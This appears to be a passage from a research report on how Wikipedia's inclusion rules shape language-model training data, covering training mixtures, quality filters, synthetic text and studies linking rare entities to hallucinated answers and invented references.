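Naser proposes filtering out invented references by trusting only those that several models produce independently. Real papers matched 16.5% of the titles that only one model produced, compared with 95.6% of those that three or more produced. The filter suits a reader who wants a safe list, but it discards every real paper that only one model produces, and these are likely to be obscure. If a developer trained a model with such a filter, or with a database check, the model could learn to avoid citing real papers outside the databases. No study here tests this, but it would be a direct way for an inclusion rule to affect a model's behaviour.

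### Invented references in published papers

People have started to publish references that models invent. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN (working papers, mainly in social science) and PubMed Central (biomedical journal articles). They searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1%. They then used a model to remove references to things like news stories and to clean up badly extracted titles, and searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

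Some titles always remain, because no database is complete. Zhao, Wang and colleagues don't call all of them fake. They treat the share of unmatched references before chatbots were in wide use as the normal level of error and count only the excess:

estimated hallucination rate = unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before.

A real paper in an unindexed journal would also have gone unmatched in 2021, so subtracting the baseline removes most of the error that affects Naser's figures. By August 2025, the excess over the baseline was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would contain 146,932 invented references from 2025 alone.

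The method assumes that people haven't begun to cite real works that aren't indexed more often. If the databases take months to add new papers, for example, a 2025 article's references to new papers will be harder to match than a 2021 article's, because the databases have had time to add the older ones. But invention better explains most of the rise, because the unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and later rose most in the fields whose abstracts showed the most signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). The method can also miss an invented reference that enough people copy, because it accepts any title that several papers cite on Google Scholar.

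Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. Their senior authors were also less experienced. On arXiv, they had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors, although the difference in output had nearly disappeared by 2025.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues could not tell which unmatched references were invented, so they gave each one a probability based on how far the share of unmatched references at that date exceeded the normal level. If 1% of references normally go unmatched and the figure rises to 1.5%, for instance, each unmatched reference has a one in three chance of being invented. To find out who receives the false credit, they then compared the names in the unmatched references with those in real references from the same month and field.

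Authors named in invented references were 22% less likely to match any real researcher's profile, so many of the names are invented too. Those who did match were usually prominent, with 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in the comparison references. Male names were also 6.4 percentage points more common. The matching could explain part of the skew towards prolific people, because a new title is easier to connect with someone who has hundreds of papers than with someone who has three. It can't explain all of it, since the real references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors. An invented reference may therefore credit a well-known scientist with work that nobody did, while the researchers who did the closest real work get no credit.

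Editors and moderators catch few invented references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central and found that 85% of the false references remained after journal publication. arXiv's moderators don't systematically check references, but by August 2025 the rate of invented references among the papers they rejected was 2.2%, about 4.5 times the rate among accepted papers. An estimated 79% of the invented references sent to arXiv still got through.

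arXiv has since added an inclusion rule of a different kind. From 1 October 2026 each submitter may send only two papers a month, a limit that arXiv describes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* as a stopgap in response to AI. It should slow down people who use models to produce papers in bulk, but it doesn't depend on what a paper says, so a careful third paper has to wait while a first one with five invented references may get in.

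## How inclusion rules reach a model's training data

An encyclopedia's inclusion rules can affect a language model only if they change the text the model trains on. Most directly, developers can include the encyclopedia itself in the training text, and can include it more than once. They can also use it as a guide when choosing other web pages to include, or have another model write new text from its articles. Other websites also republish its articles, and developers may collect those copies along with the rest of the web.

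### How often a model trains on an article

Developers choose a mixture of sources and decide how many times the model will go through each one. A complete pass is called an epoch. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes sampling without replacement within each epoch, so no text is drawn again until the epoch ends. Meta's *LLaMA* (2023) reports one pass over most of the training text but 2.45 passes over Wikipedia, which made up 4.5% of the mixture.

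One of the most detailed recent accounts is of Soofi S, a German and English model that a publicly funded German consortium trained in spring 2026. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, list every source and how often they repeated it. The pool of text for the main phase contained English Wikipedia five times, and the pool for a shorter second phase contained it twice. The model trained on about 87% of the first pool and went slightly more than once through the second. If the sampling was even, the expected number of times it trained on a document is

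exposures = *r*₁ × (20.0 / 23.05) + *r*₂ × (6.58 / 6.30),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the numbers of copies in the two pools, and each fraction divides the trillions of tokens used by the trillions available. For an English Wikipedia article this gives 5 × 0.87 + 2 × 1.04, or about 6.4.

| Document | Copies in first pool | Copies in second pool | Expected exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia article | 5 | 2 | 6.4 |
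| German Wikipedia article | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| High-quality web page, newest collection | 3 | 1 | 3.6 |
| High-quality web page, older collections | 3 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Medium-high-quality web page | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Medium-quality web page | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool sizes are approximate. The table also understates how often the content of some web pages appears in training, because the pools include machine-written rephrasings of good pages and the same page may be in more than one source. Still, the last row shows how much selection matters, since Droste and colleagues used none of the more than 4 trillion tokens in the medium-quality group.

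Suppose Tarnbeck Boats, the invented boatbuilder, has a Wikipedia article, one page in the older high-quality collections and three medium-high pages. The model would train on documents about the company roughly 11.6 times, and 6.4 of those exposures would be to the article. If editors had deleted the article before the developers copied Wikipedia, the total would be 5.2. A company with a thousand medium-high pages would lose less than 1% of its exposures from the same deletion. This calculation ignores document length, so a long newspaper feature could still teach the model more than a short article.

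Other developers give Wikipedia less weight than the best web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers had 3.69 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks and used 2.51 billion in the main training text, so an average article had about a two in three chance of being included. The best web pages could appear up to seven times, so a good newspaper feature about Tarnbeck Boats might get ten times the exposure of its encyclopedia article. The developers reasoned that a small source, even a valuable one, has little effect at this scale and is more useful in a later stage of training.

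Olmo 3's Wikipedia text dates from March 2023, more than two years before the model's release, so articles created or deleted after that could not affect the model through this text. Some developers also save Wikipedia for the end of training. *Apertus* (2025) lists 33 billion tokens of cleaned Wikipedia text in the last of five pretraining stages. Droste and colleagues also use much of their best text late in training, because they expect it to have the most effect while the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, is falling.

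### Filters built from Wikipedia

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers discard most of that archive. Olmo 3's developers started with 252.6 billion documents and used 3.15 billion, or about one in 80. They removed many of the others as duplicates, spam or text in other languages. Developers commonly score the remaining pages with a program called a quality filter.

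One kind of filter is a classifier. Developers collect pages they consider good, take a random sample of the web for comparison, and count the words and short phrases on each page. The program then finds a weight *w* for each word or phrase count *x* so that

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …))

is close to 1 for the good pages and close to 0 for the random ones. The constant *b* sets the starting point. Once the weights are fixed, the program can score any page, including pages about subjects that none of the examples covered.

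OpenAI's examples of good text for filtering GPT-3's web data included Wikipedia, books and web pages that were popular on Reddit. Such filters can admit far more text than Wikipedia itself contains. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* (2021) describes training a copy of one of the smaller GPT-3 models on 12 gigabytes of English Wikipedia and about 24 times as much web text (292 gigabytes) that a filter had matched to Wikipedia's style.

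According to *Dolma* (2024), Meta used Wikipedia in two filters for LLaMA's training data. The first estimated how similar a page was to Wikipedia by measuring how well a simple language model could predict its text. The second used a classifier to distinguish pages Wikipedia cites from random pages, and Meta discarded pages that didn't resemble the cited ones.

The second filter could extend Wikipedia's source rules to the rest of the web. Editors cite a newspaper more once they accept it as reliable, and its pages become examples of what the filter should keep. If they deprecate the newspaper, its pages gradually disappear from the examples. The filter then gives higher scores to pages that read like the accepted sources, even on sites that Wikipedia editors have never discussed.

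A classifier that counts words can learn a source's subjects and style more easily than its accuracy. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's description and used it to score about 9,900 articles from factually reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. They found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. The filter's training examples may be part of the reason. In the public reconstruction of the Reddit collection that they used, the *Daily Mail* was among the ten most common websites, with 58,000 pages, although Wikipedia had deprecated it as a source in 2017.

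Meta's filter used only pages that Wikipedia cites, so it may separate reliable from unreliable outlets better than GPT-3's filter, but Gururangan and colleagues didn't test it. On the available evidence, the filters probably spread Wikipedia's choice of subjects and its formal style more than its standards of reliability.

### Whose pages the filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues also ran the rebuilt GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score depended on each feature of the school and its surroundings, holding the others constant.

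- A school in an entirely rural county would score 6.9 percentage points lower than one in an entirely urban county.
- The score rose by one point for every 17-point increase in the share of local adults with a college degree.
- It also rose by about one point when local home values doubled or the school had four times as many pupils.

These factors each had a modest effect and together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. An article's subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added nine points. If developers used this filter, a pupil's short review of a village café would be much less likely to reach a model than the same pupil's long essay about the president.

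For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million websites run by adults, each with an "about" page, and used a program to extract how the owners described themselves, including their occupations. They then scored a random page from each site with ten filters, and simulated keeping only the top 10% of pages or removing only the bottom 10%. A filter that treated all occupations alike would keep or remove about 10% of each occupation's pages.

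| Examples of good text | Occupations kept most often | Occupations removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | Sopranos (33%), conductors (32%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
| Pages popular on Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), realtors (26%) |

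The first two rows partly match the subjects that Wikipedia covers. Mayors and conductors are more likely than quilters to have articles, and their websites are also more likely to pass the filters. An entity without an article may therefore have the page it published about itself filtered out too. But both Wikipedia-based filters kept more than 20% of pages from sites about research and universities, so Monperrus's pages would probably do well.

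Home inspectors' pages do badly under all three filters, including the one in the third row, which doesn't use Wikipedia, so Wikipedia can't fully explain why their pages were removed. Simple rules about page length, repetition and common words also removed 42% of jewelry designers' pages without using any reference work. The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of examples. Lucy and colleagues based two filters on Wikipedia articles, a classifier and a measure of predictability, and the two filters' ratings of topics were only loosely correlated, at 0.38.

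Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, but developers combine several and choose their own cut-offs. Neither study measured whether a filter removes more pages about entities without a Wikipedia article than about similar entities with one, which is the measurement that matters most for step 2. Entities whose articles were narrowly kept or narrowly deleted would provide suitable pairs for this test too.

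### New text written from old articles

Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, and some of that text is based on Wikipedia. In *SYNTH*, the AI company Pleias describes a collection it built by having models expand 50,000 "vital" Wikipedia articles into exercises, creative writing, summaries and other texts. Vital articles cover subjects that Wikipedia editors list as especially important, so this collection adds a stricter inclusion rule on top of notability.

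Droste and colleagues cite a version of the dataset with 79.6 million texts, totaling more than 41 billion words, from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles. That averages about 700,000 words per article.

The first pool of training data for Soofi S contained 120 billion tokens of English text from SYNTH and 50 billion from five copies of English Wikipedia. If SYNTH's text is spread evenly over its source articles, each accounts for about 2 million tokens. An average English Wikipedia article accounts for about 7,000 across all five copies, assuming roughly seven million articles. The real gap in information is smaller, because a maths exercise or story in SYNTH may barely mention the subject of its source article.

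This route adds almost no text about the entities that deletion discussions usually concern. A chemist or boatbuilder of borderline notability won't be on a list of vital subjects, so even if editors keep the article, Pleias won't expand it. Synthetic text of this kind therefore widens the gap in coverage between the famous and obscure entities that Wikipedia includes.

Olmo 3's developers had a model write reading-comprehension questions and answers based on Wikipedia passages. They used 3.0 billion tokens of the result in a later stage of training, more than the 2.51 billion tokens they took directly from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. If the passages included even one about an obscure subject, such as a small village, Olmo 3 would train on the village's name and some facts about it again, in different words. The developers wanted to improve reading comprehension, and in a small trial the data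 raised scores on a group of question-answering tests by nearly two points. They didn't measure whether the model learned more about the subjects of the passages.

Soofi S's training text also included Wikipedia-style rewrites of encyclopedic content, repeated five times in the first pool. Droste and colleagues give only the total size of the collection that contains these rewrites, so the rewrites' share is unknown.

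### Copies on other websites

Anyone may republish Wikipedia's text, and many websites do. If a hundred sites copied the article on Tarnbeck Boats and a developer collected every copy, the article would appear a hundred extra times in each training epoch.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, keeps most plain copies of an article out of the training data. Olmo 3's developers first removed exact copies, which cut their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. They then looked for near-copies, including pages that appeared on several websites with different headers or footers, and kept only the most recently collected page from each group, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, they removed long passages that recurred across the remaining pages. After these steps, a hundred plain copies of an article should shrink to about one.

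If editors delete an article after a mirror site has copied it, the mirror could supply the only version in the training text, and even one copy can matter. Mirrors therefore probably do more to weaken the effect of late deletions than to add copies of surviving articles.

Paraphrases are harder to remove. If a travel site rewrites an article about a village in its own words, deduplication would probably not remove the new page. Nobody has counted such pages in the training collections described here, so it is unknown how much text enters this way. Pages from other databases may contribute less, because developers often remove pages with too many symbols or too little ordinary text. The MaRDI portal's record of Monperrus, for example, consists largely of labels and identifiers.

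### Does a tiny share matter?

Wikipedia makes up a very small share of the training text for some language models. It was only 0.04% of Olmo 3's main mixture, and English Wikipedia was about 0.24% of the text that Soofi S trained on. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a mixture of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web, with no separate Wikipedia source. The share can be much larger in small research models. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), 6.0% of the mixture is Wikipedia and another 7.4% is from "Wikiref".

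A model's exposure to Wikipedia can increase even as Wikipedia's share of the training data falls, because training mixtures have grown so much. Wikipedia made up 4.5% of LLaMA's 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 63 billion tokens across 20 languages. Soofi S trained on about 64 billion tokens of English Wikipedia alone. Wikipedia's share was almost 20 times smaller than in LLaMA, but the number of passes over an English article rose from about 2.5 to 6.4.

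For an obscure entity, the right measure is also an article's share of the model's exposures to documents about that entity, rather than its share of the whole mixture. In the Tarnbeck Boats example, that share is 55%, though the article is a vanishingly small part of 27 trillion tokens. But the objection has some force for models like Olmo 3, which may train on the article once or not at all. Even if the article makes up most of the training text about an entity, it could still be too little to learn from.

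Other sources can also make a Wikipedia article unnecessary. Droste and colleagues licensed 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade publications, mostly regional dailies. In the first pool, these came to 300 billion tokens, compared with 7 billion from German Wikipedia. A Rhineland village without an encyclopedia article might appear in hundreds of these reports. A similar English village would lack this coverage unless its regional newspaper's pages got through the web filters.

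The objection is stronger for the filters, because many newer ones don't use Wikipedia as a model of quality. Olmo 3's developers instead used answers to instructions, explanations from a Reddit forum and conversations with chatbots, following the approach of an earlier dataset, DCLM. FineWeb-Edu, another widely used collection, consists of web pages chosen for their educational value. OPEN-1B's web text comes from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu.

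The newer filters still affect which entities a model reads about, and they will probably favor a page that explains photosynthesis over one that advertises a quilting business. However, this preference no longer comes from Wikipedia's editors. Chatbots and forum users may have learned from Wikipedia, but that connection is too loose to pass on decisions about notability or a newspaper's reliability. For models that rely on these filters, Wikipedia's rules now have little influence, through filtering, on which pages are selected from the wider web.

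Direct copying and synthetic text are therefore the best-documented routes in recent models. The evidence for them supports step 2 for entities that have a Wikipedia article and little other coverage, at least in training mixtures like Soofi S's. It doesn't show that Wikipedia controls training data in general.

### What closed developers keep private

All these calculations depend on developers publishing their training mixtures, and few do. Droste and colleagues complain that for most models with downloadable weights, developers disclose little about the training text beyond its total token count. Lucy and colleagues found that prominent commercial models often lack the documentation needed to study their filters in detail.

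Outsiders usually can't find out how many times a closed model was trained on Wikipedia, which language editions its developers used or when they copied them. They also can't tell what examples its quality filters were trained on, or how much of its synthetic text started from encyclopedia articles. Without this information, they can't do the exposure calculation for Tarnbeck Boats. A correct answer about Tarnbeck Boats wouldn't show that the model learned the facts from Wikipedia, because it could have learned them from the newspaper.

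## Why models invent more about things they have rarely read about

If deleting an article halves the mentions of Tarnbeck Boats in a model's training data, the model may not learn who founded the company. When a user asks, it may make up a founder or say it doesn't know. Researchers have repeatedly found that models give fewer correct answers about entities that rarely appear in their training data. Whether models also invent more about these entities depends on how developers trained the models, and at least one model has given fewer false answers about obscure entities than about famous ones.

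### Early counts of documents and page views

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took thousands of quiz questions and counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

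Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare things are simply harder. People who could see the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that these questions aren't harder. The researchers also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that having fewer documents causes the errors.

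Their counts suggest that a model needs to read the fact itself, and that reading the subject's name often isn't enough. When the subject and the answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents that mentioned the subject alone no longer predicted accuracy. An article on Tarnbeck Boats that never names the founder would therefore do little to help a model answer a question about the founder.

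Counting documents in this way takes a lot of computation. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views as an easier way to estimate how often people discuss an entity. They built a test, PopQA, by turning statements from Wikidata into about 14,000 questions of 16 kinds. A late version of GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least viewed subjects. Even that 19% probably overstates what the model had learned, because a model can often guess someone's country from their name.

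Both studies compare well-covered and poorly covered entities that editors of reference works had already admitted. Only entities with a Wikipedia article have page views, and the program Kandpal and colleagues used could recognise only entities listed in Wikidata or DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. Kandpal and colleagues also ranked the trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in Wikipedia and in four other training collections. The Wikipedia ranking correlated with the others at 0.87 to 0.91. Facts that are common in Wikipedia therefore tend to be common elsewhere too, so these studies can't separate the effect of having an article from the effect of fame.

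In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted wrong answers separately from admissions of ignorance. They put about 18,000 questions to 16 models and told them to answer "unsure" if they were not confident. They defined the head as the most popular entities that together accounted for a third of all popularity, and the tail as the least popular entities that accounted for the last third. The tail included more than 99.9% of films.

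Their figures make it possible to calculate a guess rate, the share of questions a model couldn't answer correctly on which it gave a false answer anyway:

guess rate = wrong / (wrong + unsure).

| Model | Entities | Correct | Wrong | Unsure | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 39% |
| GPT-4 | Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% | 20% |
| Llama 2 70B | Head | 16.2% | 30.3% | 53.5% | 36% |
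| Llama 2 70B | Tail | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% | 41% |

Llama 2 and GPT-4 were both much less likely to answer correctly when questions were about rarely covered subjects. Llama 2 gave more false answers to these questions, but GPT-4 gave fewer because it more often answered that it was unsure.

### Nearly 8,000 entities that people asked about

WildHallucinations is more useful for studying inclusion rules because 52% of its entities had no Wikipedia page among their sources. Zhao and colleagues collected 118,785 answers, one per entity from each of 15 models. They compared eight of the models on entities with and without a Wikipedia page, and all eight had lower strict scores on those without one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops.

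They conclude that models hallucinate more about entities without Wikipedia pages. The strict score alone can't establish this, because it counts an abstention as a failure, so a model that abstained more often on these entities would also score lower. But GPT-4o declined to answer only 4.5% of the time. Even if every refusal concerned an entity without a Wikipedia page, refusals would explain at most about nine points of its drop.

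The checking program is another source of doubt. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the claims it had marked as unsupported for 50 entities and found that 19% to 27%, depending on the model, were not mistakes. Under the strict score, one false alarm fails a whole answer. GPT-4o's answers contained about 27 claims each, and the program marked about 8% of them as unsupported. If a fifth of those marks were wrong and they fell at random, roughly a third of fully accurate answers would fail.

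Zhao and colleagues report that false alarms affected the three models they reviewed about equally. They don't report whether false alarms were equally common for entities with and without Wikipedia pages. Claims about entities without a page are harder to check, so some of the gap between the two groups could come from checking errors.

They also measured rarity directly, by how surprising a small model, Llama-3-8B, finds the entity's name:

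perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token in the name).

A name has low perplexity when a language model assigns it a high probability. Models without web search scored much worse on names with high perplexity, and the scores of Mixtral-8x22B and Claude 3 Opus fell most. Perplexity is a convenient measure but partly circular, since it uses one model's predictions of a name to explain how well other models score on it. An obscure village with an ordinary name can also be misclassified as a common entity.

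Retrieval helped less than one might expect. Zhao and colleagues switched off web search in four models that normally used it, and three did worse. The fourth, Perplexity's Sonar-Large, did slightly better without it. Models with search did better on rare names than those without, but Cohere's two search models still scored lower on entities that lacked a Wikipedia page. In 44% of a sample of 119 unsupported claims from those two models, the model had retrieved the right text but not followed it.

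### Facts that appear exactly once

These studies show a pattern but don't explain why a model would state something false when it could give no answer. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, offer a statistical explanation for arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. The name of a company's first boat is an example. Systematic facts follow from rules, so a model can learn from examples that 17 is less than 252,395 even if nobody has ever written that down. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which builds on their framework, also notes this.

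The explanation needs an estimate of how many arbitrary facts a model has not seen. Imagine ten documents that each state one fact. Four state fact A, three state fact B, and facts C, D and E appear once each. If someone had set aside one document at random, it would have contained something new only if it was the document stating C, D or E. The chance of that is 3 in 10, so about 30% of further documents from the same source should also state a new fact. This is the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

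*M* = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of documents).

The argument then runs as follows.

1. After training, a share of about *M* of any further documents would state facts that the model has never seen.
2. A calibrated model assigns probabilities that match how often things turn up in real text, in the way that it rains on about 30% of the days for which a good forecaster gives a 30% chance. It therefore gives unseen statements a total probability of about *M*.
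3. Nothing in the training text distinguishes the true unseen statements from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous. There is one true name for the first boat and a huge number of plausible false names.
4. Almost all of that probability therefore goes to false statements, and the model produces them at a rate of about *M*.

Kalai and Vempala prove a version of this that holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

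hallucination rate ≥ *M* − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents and miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities are from being calibrated.

Suppose a model trains on a million documents about small companies, each stating one fact, and 200,000 of the facts appear exactly once, so *M* is 0.2. If there are ten million possible falsehoods for every fact, the third term is 0.00003, and 7/√*n* is 0.007. If the model were perfectly calibrated, at least 19.3% of the statements it generated about such companies would be false. If its miscalibration were 0.05, the minimum would be 14.3%.

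The 200,000 facts matter because their number indicates how many other facts the model has never seen. The bound doesn't imply that the model gets those 200,000 wrong, since in principle it could memorise all of them. A separate problem is that real models often fail to learn a fact from a single reading, and the results of Kandpal and colleagues probably reflect both problems.

Kalai and Vempala expected that few references to papers would appear only once in training text, because authors list their papers on websites and several indexes record them. They concluded that invented references must have some other cause, such as models having too little capacity to store everything. That reasoning now looks doubtful for obscure papers, because Zhong and colleagues hardly ever found them in training text.

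### What deleting an article changes

Suppose the article on Tarnbeck Boats states three facts, and the training collection also includes a newspaper feature and a page on the port's website.

| Fact | Documents with the article | Documents without it | Change in facts seen once |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port where the company works | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| The founder's name | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| The name of its first boat | 1 | 0 | −1 |

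If editors delete the article before developers copy Wikipedia, the founder's name appears in the collection once instead of twice, and the first boat's name no longer appears. The number of facts seen once stays the same, so the bound barely changes, even though the model can no longer learn the boat's name.

A stricter inclusion rule could move the bound in either direction. Take the million documents again and suppose that the rule removes 50,000 one-fact articles. If 40,000 of them state facts that appear twice and 10,000 state facts that appear once, then

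*M* = (200,000 + 40,000 − 10,000) / 950,000 = 24.2%.

If the numbers are reversed, *M* falls to 17.9%. The model would then invent less when it generates text freely, because a larger share of what it had read was repeated. But its training text would have lost 40,000 facts, compared with 10,000 under the first assumption.

People also ask about things that are missing from the training data, such as the name of Tarnbeck's first boat. Kalai and colleagues extend the bound to models that respond to prompts, but they assume that the prompts have the same distribution as those in the training data. They expect more errors when the distributions differ, so the bound probably underestimates errors about excluded entities.

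### How far to trust the bound

The proof assumes that each document states at most one fact, that all the training text is true, and that documents are independent samples from a world that doesn't change. Kalai and Vempala chose most of these assumptions to make the model's task easier, so that hallucination under them would suggest at least as much hallucination in practice. But they accept that the simplification could instead make the task harder. For instance, models might hallucinate less when one document contains several connected facts, as an encyclopedia article does.

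The most contested assumption is regularity, which requires every unseen statement to be equally likely, on average, after training. Real facts are more predictable than that. The founder of a boatyard in Brittany probably has a French name, and a model that learns this can guess better than chance.

*Innovation* (2026) shows that without the part of this assumption that concerns probabilities, an error term in the bound grows with the number of documents. In the example above, the third term would rise from 0.00003 to 30. With a large enough collection, the bound falls below zero, and since a rate can't be negative anyway, it no longer constrains the model's rate. The proof then no longer rules out an accurate model, though this doesn't show that the model would be accurate.

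Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by training very simple models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in their output rose from about 0% to about 50%. That increase is only about half of what *M* alone would suggest, because the models also became less calibrated. Hallucination also increased with the share of facts seen once when Miao and Kearns fine-tuned larger language models on biographies.

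Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight setups. Repetition makes a model overconfident about the repeated examples, which leaves less probability for everything else, including falsehoods.

Developers who repeat Wikipedia in training, as Droste and colleagues did, may therefore reduce hallucination as a side effect. But Miao and Kearns didn't test encyclopedias or examine whether repeating some entities makes a model worse on the others.

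### In Wikipedia but not in the model

An entity can appear in Wikipedia without a model learning much about it. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and chose up to three names from each passage. They tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B could supply each name without seeing the passage, and the models recalled roughly half.

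The test was lenient, since a name counted as known if any of three prompts produced it or something close to it. Some successes may also be lucky guesses, especially where the answer was a country. But Brink and colleagues excluded names that matched the title of the page, so they didn't test the subjects of the articles. Their result applies more to people and places mentioned in articles about something else, as a chemist would be if editors merged her biography into the page on her laboratory. All three models are small, and a larger one would presumably recall more.

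Even when a model has learned the right fact, it can give a more famous but wrong answer. One question in *Head-to-Tail* is who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title.

Hu and colleagues, who found models confusing similar scientists even when they knew the relevant facts, give a formula for this kind of error. When a common association competes with a rare correct one, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly

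(frequency of the wrong association / frequency of the right one) × (confidence in the wrong answer / confidence in the right one).

If a model has read about Palahniuk's novel 50 times as often as about Woods's, and is equally confident in either answer once it has settled on a book, the formula gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of Palahniuk. Much of that result follows from the formula's assumption that the details in the question don't shift the odds. A model that used the date properly would avoid the error. Still, errors like this one suggest that an article may help less than its length implies if its subject shares a name or description with somebody famous.

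### Larger models and more cautious ones

Larger models know more, but researchers disagree about how much size helps with obscure entities. Mallen and colleagues found that it hardly helps. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a model with 6 billion parameters was right 15% of the time, one with 20 billion 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 19%. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains from size on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. The two groups probably tested different levels of obscurity, because Kandpal and colleagues took their rare questions from a set mostly about popular subjects.

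The gains were steady but slow. Kandpal and colleagues extended their trend line and estimated that BLOOM would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on the rare questions. Elsewhere in the paper they give an example of one quadrillion, a thousand times fewer, so the estimate mainly suggests that size alone was a poor solution. Developers have since improved models in many other ways, but the pattern remains. In the test by Zhong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better than GPT-4o on the most cited papers, but both failed almost completely on the least cited ones.

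Making the early models larger barely reduced their guessing. On *Head-to-Tail*'s open-domain questions about common kinds of fact, Meta's first LLaMA answered 15% correctly with 7 billion parameters and 20% with 65 billion. Both versions guessed on more than 98% of the questions they couldn't answer correctly.

Across all the questions in the test, ChatGPT was right about as often as the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA (20% versus 18%), but it gave false answers to 14% of the questions, compared with 80% for LLaMA. Their guess rates were therefore 18% and 98%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That is the most plausible explanation, since LLaMA had not had this training and may have rarely followed the instruction to answer "unsure".

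Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have only been pretrained. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate. It wouldn't be calibrated as a predictor of text, but that hardly matters for an assistant.

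Later training can also encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave partial credit at most. When abstaining scores zero, even a random guess at a birthday does better, with an expected score of 1/365. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the deduction is 9 points, so answering would raise a model's expected score only if it was more than 90% likely to be right.

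In late 2026, leading models still differ widely in how often they guess. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis calculates the same guess rate in its AA-Omniscience test and calls it the hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These rates aren't directly comparable with the *Head-to-Tail* figures because the questions are different, but they show that more capable models don't necessarily guess less.

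A guess rate also has to be read together with how much a model knows, because

share of all answers that are false = (1 − accuracy) × guess rate.

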